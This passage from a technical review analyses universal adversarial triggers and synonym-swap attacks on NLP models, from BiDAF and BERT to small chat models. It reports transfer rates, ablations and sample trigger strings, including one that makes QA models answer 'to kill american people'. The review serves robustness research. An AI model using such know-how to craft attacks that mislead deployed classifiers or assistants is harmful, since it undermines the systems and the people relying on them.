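The second copy served as another source model. If a trigger exploits accidents of one trained network, a search that has to satisfy two networks should avoid some of them. For "why" questions, the search on both copies returned the same sentence as before. For the other types, the attack success rates changed as follows:

| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
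|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3% → 34.4% | 21.9% → 28.9% | 4.2% → 7.3% | 15.4% → 33.5% |
| When | 44.0% → 39.4% | 20.8% → 25.1% | 31.4% → 24.8% | 18.0% → 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7% → 42.9% | 9.4% → 14.4% | 5.9% → 30.7% | 9.4% → 8.4% |

The triggers got weaker on the source model and, in seven of nine cases, stronger on the target models. One exception was "where" on the character model, which fell by a point, or about five questions, a drop that could be chance. The other was "when" on the ELMo model, which fell by 6.6 points, to below the 26.5% that the bare date achieves. Wallace and colleagues' description of the ensemble as improving transfer except on "why" questions is therefore not quite right.

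The two "where" triggers also show that transfer depends heavily on the particular sentence. They succeed at similar rates on the source model (46.7% and 42.9%), but one succeeds five times as often as the other on ELMo, which neither search used. With one or two triggers per question type, small differences between the target models mean little.

Deleting tokens shows the overfitting more directly. Removing any single token always lowered a trigger's success on the source model, but removing tokens could raise it a lot on the ELMo model. Removing two punctuation marks and the word "known" from the "why" trigger left "why how because to kill american people." and raised its success from 49.7% to 72.9%. A shortened "where" trigger reached 51.3%, compared with 30.7% for the better of the two full ones, and a shortened "when" trigger reached 42.8%, compared with 31.4%. The "who" trigger stayed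 weak at 9.5%.

These higher rates don't measure transfer alone, because Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo model to choose which tokens to delete. The claim in their abstract that 72% of "why" questions get the answer "to kill american people" appears to refer to this shortened trigger. The attack is still realistic, since it requires only the target model's answers and not its parameters. But the rate for a trigger built without querying the ELMo model is 49.7%.

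The same trade-off appeared in an earlier attack on SQuAD and in later work on suffixes for chat models. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) created a distracting text for each question and added it to the end of the paragraph. One version used a grammatical sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. The other used a search to choose a string of ten words that did not have to make sense.

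Jia and Liang measured the damage with the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. BiDAF scored 75.5 without an attack, 34.3 with the sentences and 4.8 with the word strings. They then tested the texts made for BiDAF on a different network, Match-LSTM, which scored 71.4 without an attack. The sentences reduced its score to 32.7, but the word strings reduced it only to 58.4. The search had tailored the strings to BiDAF, and most of their effect did not transfer to Match-LSTM.

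### What word counts explain

On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues repeated the PMI analysis that had explained much of the SNLI result. They took the four tokens on either side of each correct answer and computed how strongly each token is associated with the question type. Some trigger words rank at the top. For example, "because" has the highest PMI of all words that precede answers to "why" questions. Other trigger words have no such link. The "why" trigger contains "why" and "how", which never occur in the four tokens before a "why" answer, and one "when" trigger contains "bani" and "evergreen", which never occur in the four tokens after a "when" answer.

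They also built triggers from the counts alone, drawing words at random from the ten with the highest PMI and keeping the best of twenty triggers for each question type. For "why" questions the best one never worked on any model, which is worse than the bare phrase. For the other three types it did work, and averaging their results gives a comparison with the gradient search:

| Average over "who", "when" and "where" | BiDAF (source) | Three target models |
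|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Words chosen by PMI | 24.8% | 18.0% |
| Search on one BiDAF | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Search on two BiDAF copies | 38.9% | 21.3% |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that basic word associations can't fully explain the triggers. This is clearly right on the source model, where counting adds 5 points to the bare answer and the gradient search adds 27. On one of the target models, though, counting did about as well as the search. The comparison favours counting somewhat, because they picked the best of the twenty triggers by its average success on all the models, including the targets. It still suggests that much of what the search adds is specific to the source model, and that for these three question types a good part of what transfers comes from patterns in SQuAD.

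PMI ignores word order, but word order matters a great deal for "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words before and after the desired answer ten times and tested each version on the source model. The "why" trigger fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, and its best shuffle reached 6.5%. Perhaps "because" has to be close to the answer, as in ordinary English. For the other question types, the best shuffle came within 4 points of the original order. The shuffled "when" triggers averaged 21.2%, compared with 28.6% for the date alone, so adding words in a bad order can lower the result.

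### Type matching

Wallace and colleagues also changed the desired answer in each trigger and kept the rest the same. The triggers succeeded on 40.8% of "who" questions with "jeff dean" in place of "donald trump", 45.3% of "when" questions with "april 2015" and 49.2% of "where" questions with "los angeles". "Bomb in the classroom" succeeded on 44.5% of "why" questions, more than the original phrase did. An attacker can therefore reuse the rest of a trigger with many answers of a suitable kind.

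This fits a known pattern in SQuAD models. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) proposed a heuristic of choosing a candidate answer of the type the question asks for and preferring one near words from the question. A reader can answer "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" by taking the dates next to the church's name and skipping most of the paragraph. FastQA, a simple network the researchers built around this heuristic, performed about as well as BiDAF. The heuristic covered 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined.

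*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) looks at type matching, the first part of the heuristic, in isolation. One example passage, about the theft of e-mails from Sony, contains only one date, November 2014, so BiDAF still returns the right answer when given only the word "When" from the question.

Wallace and colleagues tested for type matching by cutting every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and adding the triggers. On the source model, the attack then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. They take this as evidence that the model selects the inserted answer because it seems to fit the question type. This would also explain why the attack works on fewer than half of the full questions, where the other words still direct the model to the right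 part of the paragraph.

The result of this test could come from matching words as much as from matching types, because the triggers contain the question words themselves. One "who" trigger ends in "who who who". When the whole question is "who?", such a trigger matches all of it, while the real answer usually has no "who" beside it. Putting an answer of the wrong type into the same frame would help separate these explanations, but Wallace and colleagues didn't report such a test. They also ran the question-word test only on the source model, so it gives no direct evidence about why a trigger transfers.

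They cite Sugawara and colleagues for the claim that a model's answer often stays the same when only the question word is left. The SQuAD results support this only weakly. BiDAF returned the exact answer to 67.9% of full questions, but only 7.0% when it saw just the first word and 30.7% when it saw the first four. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give it stronger support. They removed the least important words from each question for as long as another SQuAD model kept its answer, and were left with 2.3 words on average. But the remaining words need not indicate the type of answer. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with more confidence.

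### How type matching differs from a giveaway word

On SNLI, the word "nobody" is linked to a label regardless of the premise. Type matching instead links a question to a candidate answer in the paragraph, so no list of words can capture it. It is also mostly sound, since the answer to a "who" question is a person or a group. The model goes wrong when it accepts a candidate of the right type without checking the rest of the question.

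That mistake rarely lowers a model's score on SQuAD, because the paragraph always contains a correct answer and sometimes contains no other candidate. Sugawara and colleagues examined 60 SQuAD questions by hand and found only one possible candidate for 23% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones. When there are several candidates, matching words usually helps, because for 76% of SQuAD questions the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

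This encourages models with different architectures to learn the same shortcuts, provided the shortcuts are easy to learn. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports that BERT learns question-word matching faster, and with fewer parameters, than paraphrase recognition. If that is true of other networks too, shared training data could explain why the triggers transfer at all, even though PMI cannot detect the pattern. But each network recognises a person or a reason from its own embeddings, which may be why the exact wording transfers poorly.

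The position of the trigger may also help. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture, on questions that a model could answer with any of three shortcuts (looking in the first sentence, matching words or matching types), then tested them on questions where only one shortcut still worked. Both models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, which is where Wallace and colleagues put their triggers. Moving the triggers to the end of the paragraph cut success on the source model from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who" and from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when". However, Wallace and colleagues had optimized the triggers for the front, and the "why" trigger did better at the end, with 37.4% success.

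Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, later tried the triggers on BERT, which differs from the source model in embedding, tokenization and architecture. BERT's F1 score fell by 16.8 points on "why" questions, again the largest drop, and by 8 to 9 points on the other three types. They did not test the bare answers, so it is unclear how much of this loss the frame caused.

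They also built a model that has to match more of the question to the paragraph. It splits both into small parts, such as verbs and their subjects, and looks for a match for each part of the question, with neighbouring parts matched to nearby places in the paragraph. If a sentence contains only "who" and a name, the rest of the question has no good match nearby. The triggers lowered this model's score by 3.8 points on "why" questions and by 2.0 to 5.6 points on the others, so checking the whole question seems to remove much of the weakness. It also made the model slightly worse at ordinary SQuAD questions, where it scored 84.5 against 87.8 for BERT.

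## Sentiment and paraphrase triggers, from LSTMs to BERT

Wallace and colleagues state in their abstract that their triggers transfer to other models on every task they consider, but they give no transfer figures for sentiment analysis. They attacked two classifiers separately, both bidirectional LSTMs trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. On the word2vec version, "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For the ELMo version, which reads characters, they searched for a four-character nonsense word, which cut accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%. They don't report trying either trigger on the other model. Later researchers supplied transfer figures, first for LSTMs and then for BERT and related models.

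### Triggers found without any data

The usual trigger search averages over real inputs, but Singla and colleagues generate their own. They start with a text made up only of the word "the", repeated, and swap words using the same gradient estimate as the trigger search, to make the classifier as confident as possible that the text is positive. One such text begins "energizes energizes captivated". They then run the usual search on about 300 of these texts. On the word2vec LSTM, the resulting triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as triggers found with 900 real reviews.

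*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a trigger search that needs only one sentence that does not already have the desired label. The search adds random noise to the sentence's embeddings to make ten variants and averages their gradients. It matched the ordinary search on an LSTM trained on SST, but on Yelp customer reviews it failed completely against a convolutional network that the ordinary search fooled every time.

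An attacker who has a source model therefore doesn't need its training data. Singla and colleagues also tested their triggers from the word2vec LSTM on the ELMo LSTM, where accuracy fell from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative reviews.

The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trigger, "useless endurance useless", contains a negative word that any good classifier should react to. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but "useless" evidently remained. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "bad bad bad" in front of SST reviews, accuracy on positive ones fell from 91% to 38%. This 53-point drop is almost as large as the 54-point drop from the transferred trigger.

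The other trigger, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", combines a positive adverb with the surnames of two film directors. Both LSTMs were trained on the same reviews, so both could have learned to associate these names with praise. That would be a dataset artifact, though Singla and colleagues don't report how often the names occur under each label.

### From LSTMs to BERT, and from one review collection to another

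*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* describes a search for triggers that read more like English. A text generator turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase, and the search adjusts the vector instead of the words. One trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST reviews from 89% to 27%. The researchers then tried triggers on a BERT classifier for the same dataset and on an LSTM trained on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. The table gives the loss of accuracy on the target model, in percentage points.

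| What changes | Source → target | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (both on SST) | LSTM → BERT | 14 | 51 |
| | BERT → LSTM | 41 | 25 |
| Dataset (both LSTMs) | SST → IMDB | 29 | 18 |
| | IMDB → SST | 34 | 30 |

The average loss is 33 points when the architecture changes and 28 when the dataset changes, so changing the dataset protects a model only slightly more. This is evidence that artifacts of one dataset are not the only cause of transfer. But both datasets contain film reviews, and many of the same words probably signal praise or blame in both. The triggers also carry meaning. The researchers barred a list of sentiment words from them, but phrases that mention an accident or empty windows are still gloomy.

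Random phrases also hurt the source LSTM. The most damaging of 256 random eight-word phrases from the same text generator, chosen without gradients, cut accuracy to 43% on positive reviews and from 83% to 40% on negative reviews. The full search cut accuracy to 27% on positive reviews and 9% on negative ones, so the gradient helps, but many phrases hurt this classifier. The same control isn't reported for the target models, so BERT's 14-point loss on positive reviews may owe little to the search.

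### Three encoders and a ceiling on the fooling rate

The most systematic test comes from Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*. They compared BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. Their transfer tests use three datasets:

- SST-2, the two-label version of SST.
- MRPC, in which the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases.
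- QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, so that the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

They measured success by the fooling rate.

They also introduced a new way to search. Wallace and colleagues' method looks for words that change the model's output. Tsymboi and colleagues instead pick a hidden layer $l$ and look for words that change its activations $h_l$ as much as possible, hoping that the disturbance will carry through to the output. If $t_n$ is the current trigger, they look for a new trigger $t$ that solves

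$$\max_{t}\;\sum_{x}\big\lVert h_l(t\oplus x)-h_l(t_n\oplus x)\big\rVert_q^q$$

where a larger $q$ gives more weight to the biggest changes. Computing this exactly for each candidate word would take too long, so they use a linear approximation. The method has no say over which label comes out, and it needs no labels. For a fair comparison, they also rewrote the output-based search to work without labels. Trying every layer and six values of $q$ took about 325 GPU hours, against 5 for the output-based search.

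Output-based and layerwise triggers work about equally well on the model they were found on. With up to six tokens, they had average fooling rates of 43.1% and 43.2%, respectively, over all three models and five datasets. The rates level off at 48% to 53% on SST-2 and QNLI, but at 68% to 71% on MRPC.

Simple arithmetic explains these levels. Suppose a model gives label $k$ to a share $p_k$ of inputs before the attack. A trigger that forces every input into label $k$ changes all the others, so its fooling rate is $1-p_k$. The best choice is the rarest label, which gives

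$$\text{ceiling} = 1-\min_k p_k$$

When a model predicts two labels equally often, a trigger that forces one of them can change at most 50% of its predictions. Most pairs in MRPC are paraphrases. If a model calls 68 of 100 pairs paraphrases, a trigger that forces "not a paraphrase" can change at most 68 predictions, and one that forces "paraphrase" can change at most 32.

Singla and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Their ALBERT classified 95% of paraphrases, 80.9% of the other pairs and 89.9% of all pairs correctly, which implies that about 64% of the pairs were paraphrases. Including its false positives, it must have labeled about 67.5% of pairs as paraphrases. Tsymboi and colleagues' best trigger for their own ALBERT reached 67.6%. The two ALBERTs were trained separately, so the near-perfect match is partly luck.

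Only a trigger that pushes some inputs one way and others the opposite way could exceed the ceiling. A 50% fooling rate is therefore about the best the attack could do on SST-2, but it leaves room for improvement on MRPC.

### Transfer between the three models

Tsymboi and colleagues tested transfer with three-token triggers. Each cell gives the fooling rate on the target model in per cent, first for the output-based trigger and then for the layerwise one.

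| Source → target | MRPC (paraphrase) | QNLI | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT → BERT | 22.8 / 53.5 | 45.6 / 36.1 | 30.6 / 37.5 |
| ALBERT → RoBERTa | 33.9 / 69.1 | 39.0 / 38.1 | 24.2 / 34.7 |
| BERT → ALBERT | 6.7 / 17.2 | 34.6 / 36.3 | 31.0 / 29.3 |
| BERT → RoBERTa | 60.5 / 67.8 | 22.0 / 36.0 | 17.7 / 24.1 |
| RoBERTa → ALBERT | 15.3 / 32.1 | 20.4 / 40.4 | 34.1 / 26.2 |
| RoBERTa → BERT | 55.5 / 64.6 | 18.0 / 35.9 | 36.9 / 37.7 |
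| *Average* | 32.5 / 50.7 | 29.9 / 37.1 | 29.1 / 31.6 |

On paraphrase data, BERT's output-based trigger changes 60.5% of RoBERTa's labels but only 6.7% of ALBERT's. Part of the reason is that ALBERT is less vulnerable to short paraphrase triggers in general. Even a three-token trigger found on ALBERT itself changes only 47.9% of its labels, compared with 67.8% for RoBERTa. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because BERT's trigger is 89% as effective on RoBERTa as RoBERTa's own trigger, but only 14% as effective on ALBERT as ALBERT's own.

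Transfer is also asymmetric. ALBERT's paraphrase triggers work much better on BERT than BERT's do on ALBERT, perhaps because a trigger strong enough to fool a resistant model can easily fool a weaker one. On sentiment data ALBERT is no harder to fool than the others, so a model that resists triggers on one task may not resist them on another.

Layerwise triggers did better than output-based ones in 14 of the 18 cases, with an average gain of 9.3 points. The gain was 18 points on MRPC, 7 on QNLI and under 3 on SST-2. However, Tsymboi and colleagues took the best layerwise trigger for each of the 12 layers, tried all 12 on validation data from the target model, and kept the best one, while the output-based search had only one attempt. If 12 equally good triggers had transfer rates with a standard deviation of about 6 points, choosing the best would add around 9 points on average (assuming a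 normal distribution). That much variation is plausible, given how differently two "where" triggers did on the same reading comprehension model. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning plays a crucial role and that a fairer comparison might need a different validation procedure.

### Transfer between tasks

Tsymboi and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed the task. For example, they prepended a trigger found on the BERT that judges paraphrases to inputs for the BERT that judges sentiment. To choose among the 12 layerwise triggers, they again queried the target model, this time with 256 examples from a similar dataset, such as IMDB for SST-2. Each cell again shows the output-based fooling rate, then the layerwise rate, in per cent.

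| Source → target task | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase → QNLI | 9.5 / 21.9 | 18.3 / 17.6 | 31.4 / 25.6 |
| Sentiment → QNLI | 31.3 / 36.0 | 27.5 / 21.2 | 14.0 / 15.9 |
| QNLI → paraphrase | 13.6 / 14.0 | 32.9 / 35.5 | 22.7 / 40.9 |
| Sentiment → paraphrase | 8.6 / 22.8 | 29.7 / 64.8 | 18.1 / 13.9 |
| Paraphrase → sentiment | 5.4 / 32.5 | 11.8 / 9.4 | 5.3 / 6.0 |
| QNLI → sentiment | 9.0 / 31.7 | 2.8 / 4.7 | 2.9 / 8.9 |

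Output-based triggers averaged 16% here, about half their rate between models. Layerwise triggers gained 7.1 points on average, with the same advantage in selection. Some individual triggers transfer well. "WHY voted beyond", found on RoBERTa with QNLI, changed 40.4% of ALBERT's labels on QNLI and 40.9% of RoBERTa's on paraphrase pairs.

This looks like evidence against the artifact explanation and suggests that the models share weaknesses from pretraining. But the evidence is strongest for the paraphrase task, where it is hardest to interpret. Adding "WHY voted beyond" to one sentence of a pair makes it less of a paraphrase of the other, so "not a paraphrase" may well be the right answer. Tsymboi and colleagues recognise that triggers sometimes change the correct label, but they don't measure how often, and they report no control with random words. On sentiment, where the added words are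 less likely to change the correct label, BERT and RoBERTa changed between 3% and 12% of their labels, and random words might change as many.

ALBERT is the exception, with layerwise rates of about 32% on sentiment. However, one of the triggers was "failing forcing the", and a review that starts with "failing" does sound negative.

In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, which are small generative models rather than encoders like BERT. They learned strings of 4 to 10 tokens and added them to the end of each input. On tasks including sentiment, inference, paraphrase and question answering, a single string learned on one model lowered both accuracy and confidence on others. Different teams pretrained these models, so shared starting weights can't explain the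 transfer.

### Artifacts or shared representations?

Tsymboi and colleagues favour artifacts as the explanation for transfer between models trained on the same task. Their trigger words have high PMI with the labels, as on SNLI. In QNLI, "billion", "70%" and "emperor" rank above the 94th percentile by PMI with the label for sentences that contain the answer. These words look like answers to "how many" and "who" questions, so the models may be matching answer types, much as the SQuAD models did.

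On sentiment data, high PMI is weaker evidence of dataset artifacts. This search did not exclude sentiment words, and it found triggers such as "surprisingly refreshing lest". "Refreshing" is associated with positive labels because it is praise, and PMI doesn't distinguish artifacts from words that bear on the answer. For the "not a paraphrase" label, many trigger words have much lower PMI ranks, with several of the ten listed for ALBERT near the 53rd percentile.

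Their second piece of evidence is that attacks on upper layers generally work best on the source model. Earlier research found that fine-tuning mainly changes these layers, so a model would store the quirks of a dataset there. But Tsymboi and colleagues describe the pattern as holding for all three models, including ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning cannot change the upper layers' weights more than the lower ones'. A simpler explanation is that a disturbance near the output passes through fewer layers and so has less chance to fade.

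They also suggest that triggers which work across tasks exploit flaws from pretraining, and that attacks on lower or middle layers should find them more easily. But among the layers they list, the top four supplied 11 of the 18 best triggers for transfer between tasks, and 9 of the 18 for transfer between models. These numbers are small, but they favor the upper layers instead.

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner test of representations. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and small self-attention networks on the same reviews with three kinds of pretrained embedding: FastText (a relative of word2vec), GloVe and BERT's last hidden layer. They kept the embeddings fixed during training. They searched for triggers on the LSTMs, measured each trigger's attack success rate on the target model, and divided it by the rate for a trigger found directly on that target. A ratio of 1 means the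 transferred trigger works as well as the one found on the target. Each range covers the different architectures, excluding the source model.

| Embedding of source LSTM | Dataset | FastText targets | GloVe targets | BERT targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | SST-2 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.02–0.12 |
| | Yelp | 0.42–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–0.44 |
| GloVe | SST-2 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.02–0.12 |
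| | Yelp | 0.00–0.31 | 0.31–0.73 | 0.00–0.43 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.01 | 1.16–1.56 |
| | Yelp | 0.02–0.10 | 0.15–0.37 | 0.67–0.70 |

Triggers usually still work on a different architecture if the embedding stays the same, but mostly fail when the embedding changes, even though the training reviews are identical. The exception is FastText and GloVe on SST-2, where triggers transfer almost fully between the two embeddings. Some transfer ratios exceed 1 because BERT-based models were hard to fool, which made the denominators small.

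On SNLI, by contrast, replacing GloVe with ELMo did not weaken the trigger words on entailment examples, perhaps because the artifact is stronger. "Nobody" predicts the SNLI label so strongly that a model can learn the link from any embedding. Li and colleagues excluded sentiment words, which leaves weaker clues, and a trigger built from these may depend more on where the embedding places each word.

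They conclude that embeddings matter more than architecture, but Yuan and colleagues found the opposite with input-specific word swaps. The disagreement could come from the type of attack as well as from the models.

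## Sixty-three text classifiers compared factor by factor

Yuan and colleagues trained 63 text classifiers, changing one design choice at a time to see which choices weaken transfer most. They attacked each text separately with synonym swaps instead of using universal triggers. Their study helps separate factors that the trigger experiments usually changed together. For example, moving from an LSTM to BERT changes the architecture, the embedding and the tokenization.

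### The models and the correction

Sixty of the 63 classifiers are LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs or convolutional networks (CNNs). Each type comes with one, two or four layers, and the CNN also with six, which makes ten networks. Each network has six versions. Four take whole words as input, with embeddings that start from random values, GloVe, word2vec or FastText. One takes characters, and one takes both through ELMo. The other three classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. All 63 learned to sort news items into four topics and to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

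Both attacks take their substitutes from WordNet, a database of synonyms. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) greedily replaces one word at a time, starting where a swap hurts the model's prediction most. GA, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. Yuan and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 test texts, drew 500 altered texts that had fooled the source model, and counted how many also fooled each target model.

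To measure how architecture affects transfer to a two-layer LSTM with random embeddings, the researchers attacked it with texts made for the bidirectional LSTM and the CNN that match it in everything else. To measure the effect of embedding, they used texts made for two-layer LSTMs with GloVe, word2vec or FastText. They then calculated the difference between each transfer rate and the target's base transfer rate to correct for how easy the target is to fool.

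The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. A larger gap means that changing the factor costs more transfer.

| Factor changed | News, PWWS | Reviews, PWWS | News, GA | Reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the evidence for it under GA is weak. On the news data, the figures for architecture, embedding and depth are within half a point of one another, and the table has no error estimates. Small gaps can also come from low base transfer rates. The evidence for the ranking therefore comes mainly from PWWS.

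The tokenization row is also partly confounded. Every model that reads words and characters together uses ELMo, so switching to one also changes the embedding and adds pretraining. Only the comparison between randomly initialised word models and character models changes tokenization alone.

This partly explains the disagreement over embeddings. The earlier study that ranked embedding above architecture counted BERT's last layer as an embedding, but BERT also splits text into word pieces. Under Yuan and colleagues' definitions, part of the transfer loss is therefore due to tokenization. Some disagreement remains, because triggers also transferred poorly between FastText and GloVe, both word embeddings, on Yelp reviews.

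### BERT, character models and pretraining

Transfer depends on direction. On news under PWWS, texts made for LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while texts made for the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. BERT-family models are harder to fool in general, but that explains only part of the difference between these raw rates. Texts made for other BERT-family models fooled them 39.6% of the time, about twice as often as LSTM texts did. In the other direction, BERT-family texts fooled LSTMs 80% as often as texts made for other LSTMs did.

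The next table groups the models by input, again for news under PWWS. The last two columns show the published rates averaged over the six other groups.

| Model's input | Transfer within the group | From other groups to this one | From this group to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random start | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Words, GloVe | 50% | 36% | 37% |
| Words, word2vec | 47% | 40% | 34% |
| Words, FastText | 49% | 40% | 35% |
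| Characters | 39% | 24% | 25% |
| ELMo | 68% | 33% | 34% |
| BERT family | 40% | 18% | 35% |

Adversarial texts seldom transfer between character models and other models in either direction. BERT-family models resist texts made to fool other models, but texts made to fool them transfer about as well as those made to fool word models.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that pretraining protects against transferred attacks, whether it covers only the word embeddings or the whole network. The table supports this for ELMo and BERT. The evidence for word embeddings is weak, since word2vec and FastText models are fooled about as often as models that start from random values, and only GloVe shows a modest benefit. ELMo and BERT also differ from the word models in tokenization, so their advantage can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

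They explain BERT's result by suggesting that it relies on more words, so swapping a few does less damage. They measured a word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" symbol and recording how far the probability of the correct label fell. In a news item about Hewlett-Packard's earnings, most models depended on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT family relied on more of the sentence. This analysis covers one sentence, but *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) offers some independent support. It tested a similar synonym attack, TextFooler, directly on each model. On news, TextFooler had to change 22% of the words to attack BERT, against 19% for an LSTM and 15% for a CNN.

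The same sentence suggests another cause, which Yuan and colleagues don't discuss. They tried eight substitutes for "Storage", and on each of the twelve one-layer word models, five of the eight, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had exactly the same effect. The most likely reason is that these models have no vector for such rare words and treat them all as one "unknown" token, so the swap deletes "Storage". A character model still receives the letters, and BERT still receives word pieces. If this happens often, word models share a weakness that the others lack, which would help explain why tokenization ranks first. It would also fit the finding that texts made for BERT models, which can't exploit this weakness, fooled character models 33% of the time, more often than texts made for any other group except the character models themselves.

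### Turning attacks into replacement rules

An attack on several models at once transfers better than an attack on one. Yuan and colleagues used a second genetic algorithm to choose the ensemble, scoring each candidate set by how well its best member's texts transferred to each model in the pool. The gains levelled off at about six models. In some cases the ensemble's texts fooled other models more often than the average base transfer rate, which is the rate for texts made to attack a model of the same design as the target.

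They then condensed the ensemble's behaviour into rules of the form "in a text with label $y$, replace $w$ with $\hat w$". Let $x$ be a training text with that label, $\hat x$ the same text after the swap, and $g_z$ the ensemble's score for label $z$. The strength of a rule is the average, over all training texts where it applies, of

$$g_y(x)-g_y(\hat x)+\sum_{z\neq y}\big(g_z(\hat x)-g_z(x)\big)$$

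If a swap lowers the score for "positive" from 2.0 to 0.5 and raises the score for "negative" from −1.0 to 0.2, it contributes 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. To attack a new text, the attacker applies the strongest matching rules until 30% of the words have changed, which requires no access to the target model. The rules are closer to universal triggers than the original attacks are because the attacker computes them only once, but each rule works only on texts that contain its word.

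For comparison, Yuan and colleagues built a second set of rules from word counts alone, replacing the ensemble's scores with PMI. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the ensemble | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Rules from PMI | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| PWWS on the target itself | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |

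On news, the ensemble's rules match PWWS, which queries the target model about 176 times per text. Yuan and colleagues print three news items that fooled all 63 models after a few such word replacements. In one, about NASA's budget, the only change was from "cut" to "contract".

The rules reveal odd patterns in the training data. Among the film reviews, "toilet" occurs only in negative ones and "bathroom" only in positive ones, so replacing the first with the second pushes a negative review towards "positive". "Web" and "network" are split the same way. These are dataset artifacts, since none of these words describes a film's quality. Other rules are harder to classify. "Mediocre" is more negative than "average", and a model that reacts to the difference may be right to do so.

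Counting explains most of the success of the ensemble's rules on reviews, where PMI rules do 90% as well, but little more than half of it on news. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's rules do better because they also reflect the networks' characteristics and each word's context. But their PMI formula may explain part of the gap, because it lacks the smoothing for rare words used in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

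The rules did much worse in a later test. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set a tighter limit on how much of a text may change and let each attack try ten altered versions. On news, the rules fooled BERT 22.4% of the time and an LSTM 23.5%, compared with 75.9% for the LSTM in the original study. The BERT and LSTM rates are close, but the sources differed too. Liu and colleagues attacked each model from an ensemble of the other architectures, so BERT faced texts made partly for its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. On three chat models doing the same kind of classification (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), the rules succeeded 12% to 22% of the time.

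Synonym swaps may also change a text's correct label. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 PWWS swaps in context, and the workers' average rating agreed that the meaning was intact for only 13%. Since a successful attack usually needs several swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimate that under 4% of successful PWWS attacks on BERT preserve the meaning throughout. The remaining attacks may still be valid, because a swap can change the meaning without changing the topic or sentiment. But in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people gave the original sentiment label to 72% of texts altered by nine word-based attacks, compared with 89% of unaltered ones. Some of the transfer may therefore come from changed labels, as with "nobody" on SNLI.

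### Why synonym attacks transfer better on entailment

Two earlier studies found that altered texts transfer much better on entailment than on review classification. Jin and colleagues compared SNLI with IMDB. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which used BERT to propose the substitutes, compared MultiNLI with IMDB. The table averages their figures over all pairs of source and target models.

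| Study | Dataset | Target's ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on texts made for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| | SNLI | 86.7% | 58.6% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | IMDB | 93.0% | 80.0% |
| | MultiNLI | 82.6% | 54.3% |

The loss is about 5 and 13 points on reviews, and 28 points on entailment in both studies.

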